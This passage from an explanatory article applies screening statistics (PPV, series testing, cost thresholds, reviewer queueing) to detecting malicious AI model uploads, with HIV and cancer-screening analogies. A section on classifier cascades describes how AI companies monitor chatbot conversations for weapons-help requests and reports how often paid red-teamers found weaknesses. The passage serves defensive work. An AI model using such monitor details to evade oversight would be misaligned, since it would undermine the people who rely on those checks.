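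A better sign is one an attacker can't easily avoid. One of those two models was supposedly a language model needing about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10 kilobytes. The mismatch proves nothing by itself, but flags on uploads like this deserve much more attention.

Nobody knows how many dangerous tools fell outside the group Bouchaud and Semenzin chose to test. They collected popular Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task but tested models for only one, image editing, and they did not cover private Spaces or those that restrict access. A platform that targets one group should therefore keep auditing a random sample of everything else, to check that the group still contains most of the dangerous tools.

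### PPV for other tests and prevalences

The table below gives the PPV of a test that catches 90% of dangerous items. One in 100,000 is close to the rate of real attacks among Hugging Face uploads, and one in 1,000 is close to the rate of malicious uploads of all kinds. In the first five rows, moving down one row has almost the same effect as moving one column to the right, because making dangerous items ten times more common raises the PPV about as much as cutting false alarms by a factor of ten. If the test catches only 45%, the odds that a flagged item is dangerous are halved, so a PPV of 47% becomes 31%, while one of 99% becomes 98%.

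| Prevalence | False-alarm rate 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 48% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 in 9 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

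## Confirming a flag with a second test

PickleScan would have to cut its false alarms 80-fold for half of its flags to be correct. A platform can often make a bigger improvement by giving every flagged upload a second test and acting only if that is positive too. The second test can be slow and expensive because few uploads reach it.

### Combining two tests

Suppose a platform has 100,000 uploads, 100 of them dangerous, and two scanners, A and B. Each catches 90% of dangerous uploads and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A flags 90 dangerous uploads and 4,995 harmless ones, so its PPV is 1.8%. The platform then runs B on only those 5,085 uploads. If B's mistakes are unrelated to A's, B flags 81 of the 90 dangerous uploads and about 250 of the 4,995 harmless ones, and the PPV rises to 24%.

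Doctors call this testing in series. As long as the two tests' errors are independent, their rates multiply:

sensitivity in series = sensitivity of A × sensitivity of B

false-alarm rate in series = false-alarm rate of A × false-alarm rate of B

Here the sensitivity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. A flag from either scanner has a likelihood ratio of 18, so flags from both multiply the odds of danger by 18 × 18 = 324. Compared with using one scanner, the platform misses nine more dangerous uploads and avoids 4,745 false alarms. Running B before A would produce the same final list, so the cheaper scanner should normally go first.

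The platform could instead flag an upload if either scanner does, which is testing in parallel. A dangerous upload then gets through only if both scanners miss it:

sensitivity in parallel = 1 − (1 − sensitivity of A) × (1 − sensitivity of B)

The false-alarm rate follows the same formula as sensitivity. Flagging a model when either test flags it raises sensitivity to 99%, but nearly doubles the false-alarm rate to 9.75% and lowers the PPV to 1%. Someone who avoids every Hugging Face model that any scanner has flagged is following this rule.

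### When both tests make the same mistake

The assumption that A and B make independent errors is a strong one. It means that B is no more likely to flag a harmless upload that A has flagged than to flag any other harmless upload.

Suppose instead that 4% of harmless uploads use an ordinary function that both scanners list as dangerous. Both scanners flag all 3,996 of these uploads. Each also flags 999 other harmless uploads at random, so each still has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Scanner B now clears only 989 of A's 4,995 false alarms, leaving 4,006.

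| Rule | Dangerous uploads flagged (of 100) | False alarms (of 99,900) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A alone | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Both flag it, independent errors | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Both flag it, shared false alarms | 81 | 4,006 | 2.0% |
| Either flags it, independent errors | 99 | 9,740 | 1.0% |
| Either flags it, shared false alarms | 99 | 5,984 | 1.6% |

The relevant false-alarm rate for a confirmatory test is therefore its rate among the harmless items that the first test flagged. For scanner B this is 80%, although its rate over all harmless uploads is only 5%.

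ModelScan and PickleScan each raised 16 false alarms on the PickleBall benchmark, and Ali and Case found that they were the same 16. If the errors had been independent, the scanners would have shared about one. Requiring both scanners to agree would have removed none of these false alarms, and it would have caught at most 75 of the 84 malicious files, compared with 79 for PickleScan alone.

These two scanners would work better in parallel. Flagging every file that either scanner flagged would have kept the number of false alarms at 16, and it might have caught a few malicious files that PickleScan missed.

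### How laboratories confirm HIV

HIV testing is probably the best-known example of confirmation in series. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) set out the basic sequence in *Laboratory testing for the diagnosis of HIV infection* (2014), and it is still the standard in the August 2026 edition of New York State's guideline (Tsoi, Styer and colleagues, *HIV Testing*):

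1. The laboratory looks for antibodies to the virus and for p24, a viral protein that appears in the blood before antibodies do. A negative result normally ends the testing.
2. If the sample reacts, a different test looks for antibodies again and distinguishes HIV-1 from HIV-2, which is rare in the United States.
3. If the antibody test is negative or unclear, the laboratory looks for the virus's genetic material.

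The third step is meant to catch real infections that the second may miss. In a Korean study, *Evaluation of the Bio-Rad Geenius HIV 1/2 Confirmation Assay*, a widely used second test raised no false alarms but had a sensitivity of 95.3%. Genetic testing found four infections that the second test had missed.

In a low-risk group, many positive results from a first test are false, even when the test is excellent. A hospital in Chengdu, China, tested 379,122 people, 0.31% of whom had HIV. The first test caught every infection and correctly cleared 99.88% of uninfected people, but only 71% of its positive results were correct, according to *The evaluation of low cut-off index values*.

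In Japan, where HIV is rarer still, *A Human Immunodeficiency Virus Screening Algorithm* describes 6,461 pregnant women who took a first test in 2004–2006. The test was positive for 27 women, but only one was infected, a PPV of 3.7%. A second test from another manufacturer was negative for the other 26, which raised the PPV to 100%. Because that figure rests on a single infected woman, the 26 correct negatives are better evidence. By the rule of three, even these are compatible with the second test failing to clear as many as about one in nine false alarms.

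Laboratories therefore don't diagnose HIV from the first test alone. APHL's *Suggested Reporting Language for the HIV Laboratory Diagnostic Testing Algorithm* (2025) tells them to report results as pending until the testing sequence is complete. A platform could likewise label a newly flagged model "being checked" instead of "unsafe", and pause downloads during the check. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds, so an innocent uploader would hardly notice the pause.

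Confirmatory testing has drawbacks for patients. An article in CLN, a laboratory-medicine magazine, argues for a shorter testing sequence because of incomplete testing, inconclusive results and long delays at several institutions. A platform should have less trouble with incomplete testing because it already has the model file and can start the second test automatically.

### Why the Western blot was dropped

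Until 2014, American laboratories usually confirmed HIV with the Western blot, which detects antibodies to individual viral proteins. It was the standard confirmatory test for 25 years, but by 2013 screening tests had improved enough to detect an infection earlier than the Western blot could, as CDC's *Detection of Acute HIV Infection in Two Evaluations* explains. Someone with a very recent infection could correctly test positive on the screening test and then get a negative Western blot while they were highly infectious.

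The Western blot also could not identify HIV-2, according to an APHL official quoted in MLO's *New HIV algorithm holds promise*. It was slow and often gave unclear results. The head of a county laboratory told Medical Lab Management that the chemicals for confirming one sample could cost $120 to $150.

A platform could have the same problem if it updated its scanners but not its confirmatory test. ModelShield already has this kind of gap because it runs on Linux, so it would clear a model that a static scanner had correctly flagged for a Windows payload. The platform should treat that result as "not tested" and send the model to a Windows machine or a human analyst.

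### Choosing tests that fail differently

Many countries rely on rapid HIV tests, which are cheap and need no laboratory. Most of them detect antibodies, so two different tests can give the same person a false positive, much as two scanners can wrongly flag the same AI model.

In *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017) measured how often different HIV tests give false positives on the same samples. They ran eight rapid tests on samples from six sites in sub-Saharan Africa, including 1,474 from people without HIV. Of these 1,474, the Determine test gave false positives on 124 and the Vikia test on 61, or 4%. If the two tests' errors were independent, Vikia should have reacted to about five of Determine's 124 false positives, but it reacted to 46. A third test, Stat-Pak, reacted to only six of the 124, which was still more than the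 one or so expected if its errors were independent of Determine's.

The choice of second test greatly affected how likely a patient's positive diagnosis was to be correct. At a site in the Democratic Republic of Congo where 8% of clients tested positive, a diagnosis based on Determine followed by Vikia would have had a PPV of 75.8%. Replacing Vikia with Stat-Pak would have raised it to 98.7%.

Kosack and colleagues suggest that some tests share false alarms because their manufacturers use the same viral proteins, and sometimes because the tests are the same product sold under two names. Msimanga (2023) advises health officials to start with the most sensitive test, follow it with more specific ones, and never use two tests from the same manufacturer. The nearest equivalent for a model platform would be to avoid confirming one scanner's flags with another scanner that uses the same list of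 dangerous functions.

Repeating the same test is a poor way to confirm a result. In *HIV misdiagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa*, researchers retested 13 samples that clinics had wrongly called positive, using the clinics' own sequence of tests, and eight came back positive again. Six samples that clinics had wrongly called negative all came back positive when retested. Repetition can correct a mistake by the person doing the test, but not a fault in the test itself. Rerunning a static scanner on an unchanged file is even less useful, because the scanner will nearly always give the same answer.

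The World Health Organization (WHO) now recommends that every country require three positive tests in a row. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2024) gives the expected results for 100,000 people, 1% of whom have HIV:

| | Two positive tests required | Three positive tests required |
|---|---|---|
| People wrongly told they have HIV | 47 | 1 |
| People wrongly told they don't | 10 | 12 |
| Inconclusive results | 41 | 87 |
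| PPV | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| Total cost | $365,198 | $366,830 |

The extra test adds only 0.4% to the cost because nearly everyone stops after the first. That is about $35 for each wrong diagnosis avoided, far less than the cost of a lifetime of unnecessary treatment. These figures come from a model, but field data also support a second test. In a Nigerian household survey with a prevalence of 1.4%, two positive tests had a PPV of 94%.

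WHO warns against using a third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagree. Suppose the first test has a false-alarm rate of 2%, the other two have rates of 1%, and all their errors are independent. Of 100,000 people without HIV, 2,000 would test positive on the first test, and 20 of those would also test positive on the second. Using the third test as a tiebreaker for the other 1,980 would add about 20 false diagnoses, doubling the total. WHO cites one study in which tiebreakers caused 123 of 129 false diagnoses. The American sequence also uses its third test to settle disagreements, but that test looks for genetic material, so it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason as an antibody test.

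### Static scanners followed by a runtime test

Static scanners and runtime tests should also fail in different ways. A static scanner may flag getattr wherever it appears, but a runtime test reports it only if the model then does something harmful.

Ali and Case's check of 10,000 Hugging Face models shows how ModelShield could work as a second test after static scanners. The scanners had flagged 565 models, eight of which were malicious, and ModelShield detected five of those eight.

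Ali and Case do not report how many of the 557 false alarms ModelShield would have cleared. The upper limit on ModelShield's false-alarm rate in the benchmark was about 1.2%, so up to seven of the 557 could remain. The PPV would rise from 1.4% to between 43% and 100%.

Even 43% may be slightly optimistic, because the false-alarm rate that matters is the rate among harmless files that static scanners flag. ModelAudit flagged 91 of the benchmark's harmless files, and ModelShield cleared them all. If we count only those 91 files, the upper limit on ModelShield's false-alarm rate is 3.3%, about 18 false alarms could remain, and the PPV could be as low as 21%. That would still be 15 times the PPV of the static scanners alone.

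Requiring a second test to confirm each flag misses three malicious models out of eight. The platform could recover the two that crashed by treating a crash as an unresolved flag. The extra work would depend on how many harmless models also crash.

The static stage might miss very few malicious models. Of the 41 that ModelShield found on Hugging Face, Fickling flagged all 19 in plain pickle files and ModelAudit flagged all 22 in other formats. Together they would have sent all 41 to the runtime test, although Ali and Case also write that some of the models escaped every other scanner.

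### The saving in computing

One of Ali and Case's machines can run ModelShield on about 4,856 models a day. Scanning all 3,273,389 models on Hugging Face would take it 674 days. If static scanners flagged 5.65% of those models, as they did in the check of 10,000, the same machine could run ModelShield on just the flagged ones in 38 days.

The static scanners are not free either.

| Tool | Median seconds per model | Mean seconds per model |
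|---|---|---|
| Fickling | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| PickleScan | 0.07 | 3.26 |
| ModelScan | 2.33 | 3.44 |
| ModelAudit | 2.45 | 5.60 |
| ModelShield | 12.34 | 17.79 |

The total machine time depends on the mean time per model, which a few very slow files can raise far above the median. Running all four static scanners takes an average of 12.5 seconds per model, or 474 machine-days for the whole site. Adding the 38 machine-days for ModelShield brings the total to 512, only a quarter less than running ModelShield on everything. The saving is much larger for a platform like Hugging Face that already runs static scanners on every upload, since it would only need the extra 38 machine-days. These times exclude downloading, and Ali and Case skipped files over 5 gigabytes.

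Avoiding false alarms is a better reason than saving computing power to limit which new models get the runtime test. ModelShield could raise up to about 36 false alarms a day if it tested every new model, but only about two if it tested just the ones that static scanners had flagged. Computing power is a weak reason because a single machine could test the about 3,000 models that Hugging Face gains each day, though rechecking repositories whenever they change would take more machines.

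### JFrog's second analysis

JFrog's second stage confirms flags without running the model. It extracts the code that the first stage found, turns it back into readable form and examines how the code uses each suspicious function. JFrog (2025) describes a harmless test file that other scanners on Hugging Face marked as unsafe because it contained getattr. The file used getattr only to look up "forward", the standard function that runs a neural network.

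JFrog reports that more than 96% of the models that pickle scanning marked unsafe on Hugging Face were false alarms. Ali and Case's independent check found a similar 98.6%. JFrog also makes a separate claim that its own method eliminates 96% of existing false alarms. If both JFrog figures are right, 1,000 flags would include 960 false alarms, and JFrog's method would leave about 38 of them along with the 40 malicious models. The PPV would rise from 4% to 51%, provided the method didn't wrongly clear any of the 40.

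JFrog sells the scanner, and its announcement doesn't include a figure for how many malicious models the second analysis clears by mistake. Without that figure, a reduction in false alarms is weak evidence that the second test works, because a test that cleared every model, including the malicious ones, would eliminate all false alarms.

Some kind of second test is clearly needed. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", many because they contain a type of Keras layer that can hold code. One of them had 3 million downloads a month. Users who see this label on popular, legitimate models will probably learn to ignore it.

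### Cascades that monitor chatbots

AI companies use similar sequences, called classifier cascades, to screen conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images. That method quickly rejected most of the picture with a first step that took little computation, and ran the compute-intensive analysis only on the rest.

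Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for a cascade that looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot already computes internally as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model scores the conversation too, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

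In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of what reached it. Nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, so the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%. The PPV is unknown because Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged requests were dangerous.

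They compared the system with three earlier designs, partly by paying people to try to break them.

| Design | Computing cost | Share of traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One larger model reads everything | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
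| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The probe-based cascade costs about a fortieth as much as having the larger model read everything. The evidence that it is also the hardest to break is weaker. If attempts exposed weaknesses in it at the same rate as in the oldest design, 198,000 attempts would have exposed about four on average, with a 12% chance of exposing one or none.

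In the version that used a small model first and sent about 10% of traffic to a larger one, the small model accounted for 77% of the total cost. Replacing the small model with a probe cut the cost of the whole system by a factor of eight.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether it helps to use a different kind of classifier as the second test. On a set of attempted attacks, the scores of two language models were more closely correlated than those of a language model and the probe. Combining the probe with a language model stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, even though all three were trained on similar examples.

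### Language models as second readers

A language model could also read the evidence on a flagged upload and judge whether it is malicious, which would leave fewer flags for human reviewers. Ali and Case tried something similar with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They gave it ModelShield's records of what 10,000 Hugging Face models did when they ran, along with a description of normal behaviour, and asked it to point out anything suspicious.

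ModelShield had already passed all 10,000 models, so GPT-5.5 was working in parallel with it, looking for missed cases. It found one model with a hidden payload that ran a command to create an empty file, and Ali and Case added the behaviour to ModelShield's list. The payload did no damage, so it would count as malicious only under a broad case definition.

GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms. It labeled one model malicious with high confidence because the software had checked the same list of folders twice while loading, which GPT-5.5 treated as evidence of hidden code. Ali and Case reviewed its flags by hand and found nothing wrong with the model. They don't report the total number of false alarms, so nobody can calculate a PPV.

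This mistake is a good reason not to rely on a language model's stated confidence to decide whether a flag is correct. A platform should measure the language model's error rates, as it would for any other confirmatory test, on malicious models and on harmless ones that the scanners wrongly flagged. The 557 false alarms from Ali and Case's check would be a good starting set of harmless models. If the language model wrongly confirmed none of them, its false-alarm rate on such cases would probably be below about 0.5%. Asking the same language model several times would be a much weaker check, since it may repeat the same mistake.

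## Setting the threshold and staffing the review

A platform has to decide how likely danger must be before it acts, and that depends on the action. A 1.4% chance that a model is malicious is far too low to justify deleting it, but may well justify a warning label or a twenty-minute review. The threshold also determines how many flags reach human reviewers, so a platform with too few reviewers may have to raise it.

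### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a flagged model is dangerous. If the platform acts, it risks a false alarm, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. If it does nothing, it risks a miss, and the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the platform should act whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%. Elkan derives a more general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) and notes that it can be right to act as if something were true when it is probably false.

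His example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit-card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs about $20 in annoyance whatever the size of the payment, but approving a fraud costs the full amount. With his figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment if the chance of fraud is above 4%, and a $100 payment only if it is above 15%. Similarly, a platform should act on weaker evidence when a suspicious model is getting thousands of downloads an hour, unless a false alarm would also do proportionately more harm.

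"The cost of a miss" here means the harm that acting would have prevented, which is often less than the total harm. If half of users ignore a warning label, the label can prevent only half the damage.

### Different thresholds for different actions

A platform can respond to a flag in several ways, from a warning label to a police report. The figures below are invented and compare each response with doing nothing. In this example, a malicious model left alone would do $10,000 of damage, and a police report would also prevent $5,000 of damage from the same person's later attacks.

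| Action | Cost if the model is harmless | Harm prevented if it is malicious | Act if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label | $20 | $4,000 | 0.5% |
| Quarantine (no downloads until reviewed) | $100 | $9,000 | 1.6% |
| Deletion and account suspension | $2,100 | $10,000 | 67% |
| Deletion, suspension and a police report | $47,100 | $15,000 | 90% |

Each threshold is set by comparing an action with the next milder one. Moving from quarantine to deletion adds $2,000 to the cost of a false alarm but prevents only $1,000 more harm, so the threshold is 2,000 ÷ 3,000, or 67%. Comparing deletion with doing nothing would give a threshold of 17%, and the platform would delete many harmless models when a quarantine would have protected users almost as well.

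With these figures, a flag from static scanners alone, which is right about 1.4% of the time, would justify a label but not quite a quarantine. A flag that a runtime test has confirmed would justify a quarantine. Deletion would normally have to wait for a human analyst.

The cost of a quarantine depends on how long it lasts. A pause of a few seconds for a runtime test costs almost nothing, but a two-week quarantine caused by a review backlog might cost more than the $100 in the table and would need stronger evidence to justify it.

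PyPI, the main site for sharing Python software packages, introduced a quarantine in August 2024. By the end of that year, its administrators had quarantined about 140 reported projects and cleared only one. Quarantine is a mild and reversible step, so being right 99% of the time suggests that they could have acted sooner or on weaker evidence.

### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

Many tests produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the platform chooses the score at which to flag a model. Lowering this cut-off catches more dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off.

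The curve usually starts steep and flattens out, because the highest scores contain the greatest concentration of dangerous models. A platform should keep lowering the cut-off as long as the extra cases it catches are worth more than the extra false alarms. The best point is where the curve's slope equals

(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence × cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

With 8 malicious models in 10,000 and a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope is 1,249 ÷ 100, or about 12.5. Lowering the cut-off is worthwhile only if sensitivity rises by at least 12.5 percentage points for each percentage point added to the false-alarm rate. If malicious models were ten times rarer, the required slope would be about ten times steeper, so the platform would need a stricter cut-off.

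In the earlier polygraph example, the more lenient of the two cut-offs caught six more spies but put another 1,559 loyal employees under suspicion. Choosing it makes sense only if missing a spy is at least 260 times as bad as wrongly suspecting an employee. Any choice of cut-off implies a judgment about that ratio, and people can disagree about what it should be.

Researchers often avoid deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm by choosing the cut-off that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, and therefore the Youden index. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes this kind of accuracy from a test's usefulness. This cut-off is the point on the ROC curve where the slope is 1. For a target with a prevalence of 8 in 10,000, choosing it amounts to assuming that a miss is 1,249 times as bad as a false alarm.

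Drummond and Holte, in *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, are pessimistic about detecting rare targets. They compare a classifier with whichever of two trivial rules costs less, flagging everything or flagging nothing. In one of their examples, an ideal classifier eliminates 80% of the trivial rule's cost when the two classes are equally common, but only about a quarter when one is 50 times as common as the other. They conclude that a classifier can do little about a rare event if the event's cost is fairly low, and that people have to put up with many false alarms if its cost is very high.

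The result depends on how much the scores of harmless and dangerous items overlap. It probably applies to backdoor detectors, whose evidence is statistical, but it applies less to runtime tests for malware, because hardly any harmless model gives a stranger control of the computer it runs on.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to compare whole screening rules using the same trade-off. Their measure, net benefit, counts the true cases that a rule finds and subtracts a penalty for each false alarm:

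net benefit = true alarms ÷ all items − (false alarms ÷ all items) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

The threshold is the lowest probability of danger at which someone would want to act. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one serious cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, so they consider missing a cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Each false alarm therefore offsets one-ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer.

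The table applies this to Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, in which eight of the static scanners' 565 flags were correct. The last row adds ModelShield as a second test and uses the previous section's pessimistic estimate that 18 false alarms would remain. Net benefit is per 10,000 models.

| Rule | Threshold 0.1% | Threshold 1% | Threshold 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
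| Flag everything | −2.0 | −93 | −518 |
| Static scanners | 7.4 | 2.4 | −21 |
| Static scanners, then ModelShield | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Someone willing to investigate 1,000 models to find one malicious one, a threshold of 0.1%, should use the static scanners alone, because ModelShield misses three of the eight malicious models. Adding ModelShield is better if they would investigate only 100, a threshold of 1%. The two rules are equally good at about 0.55%. At 5%, using the static scanners alone is worse than not screening. The comparison slightly favours the static scanners, since nobody looked for malicious models that all of them had missed.

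Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing rules over the whole range of thresholds that reasonable people might choose. This is useful on a platform where security staff and uploaders disagree about how bad a false alarm is. If one rule performs best at every threshold that either group would accept, they can choose it without settling that disagreement.

The formula leaves out the cost of running the test, although Vickers and colleagues explain how to subtract it. It also gives the hundredth false alarm of the day the same weight as the first, although the hundredth is worse if reviewers have run out of time.

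### How many reviewers a screen needs

The models that Ali and Case collected from Hugging Face arrived at about 2,500 a day. If static scanners flag 5.65% of them, reviewers receive 141 flags a day. Reviewing each flag for 20 minutes takes 47 hours in total, and only about two of the flagged models will be malicious.

A reviewer who spends six hours a day on reviews can complete 18. Eight reviewers can complete 144, just enough to keep up with the flags. Seven can complete only 126, so the backlog would grow by 15 flags a day and reach about 450 after a month, more than three days' work for the whole team.

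These figures assume that all eight people work every day. Flags also arrive at weekends, so a team working five-day weeks would need 11 people, plus cover for holidays and illness.

The reviews may still be worth their cost. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, each 20-minute review costs $20. Finding one malicious model takes about 70 reviews, or $1,400, compared with the $9,000 of harm that a quarantine prevents in the earlier example. But hiring and training people who can analyze a malicious model takes time, so a platform may be short of reviewers even when it can afford more.

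A platform that can't review every flag should choose which ones to skip. It can rank flags by the harm a review is likely to prevent per minute, which depends on the probability of danger, the number of downloads and the length of the review. With seven reviewers, the 15 lowest-ranked flags each day could keep a warning label and wait for new evidence. If reviewers instead took flags in order of arrival, the wait would grow every day for all flags, including those on the most dangerous models.

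### Why waits rise steeply near full load

Eight reviewers have enough capacity on average, but flags don't arrive evenly. If flags arrive at random and average 141 a day, about two days in five will bring more than the 144 that the reviewers can handle. Reviewers run out of work on quiet days and can't save the unused time for busy ones.

Utilisation is the share of reviewers' capacity that incoming work takes up. For a single reviewer, if flags arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard result in queueing theory is

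average wait = average review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With 20-minute reviews, the average wait is 20 minutes at 50% utilisation, three hours at 90% and 16 hours at 98%. The wait rises so quickly because only spare capacity can reduce a backlog, and that capacity shrinks towards zero as utilisation rises.

A team sharing one queue does better, because a flag can go to whoever is free. The table uses the equivalent formula for teams and counts only working hours. The last column shows how long the team would need to clear 60 extra flags, which could arrive in one afternoon if someone uploaded many copies of a flagged model.

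| Reviewers | Reviews possible a day | Utilisation | Average wait | Time to clear 60 extra flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 126 | 112% | Keeps growing | Never |
| 8 | 144 | 98% | 1.9 hours | 20 days |
| 9 | 162 | 87% | 10 minutes | 3 days |
| 10 | 180 | 78% | 3 minutes | 1.5 days |

The ninth reviewer cuts the average wait by more than 90%. With nine reviewers, each is idle for about an eighth of the time, and that spare capacity keeps a burst of flags from delaying every review for weeks. Delay is particularly harmful on a model platform because people can keep downloading a malicious model until someone reviews it.

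### Putting a test before the reviewers

A confirmatory test can save far more work than an extra reviewer. Suppose the platform runs ModelShield on all 141 models flagged each day, which takes one machine about 42 minutes in total. Under the same pessimistic estimate of false alarms, the number of flags sent to reviewers would fall from 141 a day to about six, which would take two hours to review.

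The six might take longer than average to review, since the test would already have removed the easy ones. Even at an hour each, one reviewer could finish them in a day.

The platform could also send reviewers every flagged model that crashes during the runtime test. If one in ten harmless flagged models crashed, this would add about 14 flags a day. The total of 20 would be slightly too many for one reviewer but comfortable for two. A platform that already employs eight reviewers could have the other six check random samples of models that passed the scanners.

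### The Dutch bowel-cancer programme

In 2014 the Netherlands ran short of capacity at the start of a national bowel screening programme. The programme sent people aged 60 to 76 a stool-sample kit, and a laboratory measured the blood in each sample. The programme invited anyone with at least 15 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool for a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes suspicious growths.

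Organisers had used pilot studies to plan the programme, but 71% of people took part instead of the expected 60%, and 10.6% of them tested positive instead of 6.4% (Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues, 2017, *Real-time monitoring of results during first year of Dutch colorectal cancer screening*). Erasmus MC (2014), a medical centre that helped evaluate the programme, estimated that the number of colonoscopies needed that year had risen from 28,000 to 64,000. The country had no spare capacity, and patients waited longer than the three-week target.

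The evaluators compared three remedies: raising the cut-off, postponing screening for some age groups, and not screening the oldest people. Raising the cut-off lost the fewest lives per colonoscopy avoided. In July 2014, the programme raised it to 47 micrograms.

| | Cut-off of 15 | Cut-off of 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of participants who tested positive | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| PPV for cancer or an advanced growth | 42.1% | 49.1% |
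| False-alarm colonoscopies per 1,000 participants | 50 | 26 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 participants | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| Advanced growths found per 1,000 participants | 30.8 | 20.6 |

Demand for colonoscopies fell by 37% and false positives by 48%, but the programme also found fewer cancers. Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues calculated that the higher cut-off would have missed 132 of the 911 cancers found in the first half of the year, and 1,351 of the 4,319 advanced growths, some of which would have become cancer.

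People near the cut-off were less likely to have cancer than the average PPV suggests. The published figures imply that about 5,100 of the colonoscopies in the first half-year were for people whose results fell between the two cut-offs. One in 39 of those colonoscopies found cancer, compared with about one in ten for people above the new cut-off. The choice of cut-off affects only the people between the two, so the cost rule should apply to them and not to everyone who tests positive.

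Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues deny that they moved the cut-off only because colonoscopies were scarce. They say the original cut-off also failed to achieve the balance of benefit and harm the Dutch Health Council had recommended. Both reasons supported the same change, so it is hard to know whether the cut-off would have moved if colonoscopies had been plentiful.

The programme could respond within months because it tracked positivity and PPV weekly, used a test with an adjustable cut-off, and had a model for predicting the effect of each option. An AI model platform should have all three ready before it starts, because capacity can also fall without warning. *Modelling optimal use of temporarily restricted colonoscopy capacity* reports that the Dutch programme had only 35% of its normal colonoscopy capacity when it restarted in June 2020 after a pause for the Covid-19 pandemic.

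### AI triage in breast screening

A programme can spend less time on cases that are probably harmless instead of reviewing fewer cases. In Sweden, where radiologists are scarce, two of them normally read every breast X-ray. The MASAI randomised trial tested whether AI could identify which X-rays needed only one reader.

The trial assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each X-ray a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

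| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of recalls that were cancer | 30% | 26% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that with AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and the programme found 29% more cancers. The number of false alarms hardly changed, at 772 with AI and 765 without.

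Some of the extra cancers found in the AI group might never have caused harm, so a more informative measure of screening quality is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to test whether AI raised the rate by more than 20%, and it ruled that out. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

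This is unusually strong evidence that a screen can cut its reviewers' work by almost half without missing more cases. It doesn't show that software can safely replace reviewers, because a radiologist read every X-ray. Those readings may have mattered a great deal, since *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87% of cancers found by screening but only 45% of interval cancers. The trial also can't separate the effect of sorting the X-rays from that of marking suspicious areas on them.

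A model platform couldn't have a person review every upload, but it could apply the same idea to flagged ones. One reviewer could check those with low risk scores, and two could independently check the rest. The platform should also keep count of cleared models that later turn out to be malicious, which are its equivalent of interval cancers.

### What rarity does to reviewers

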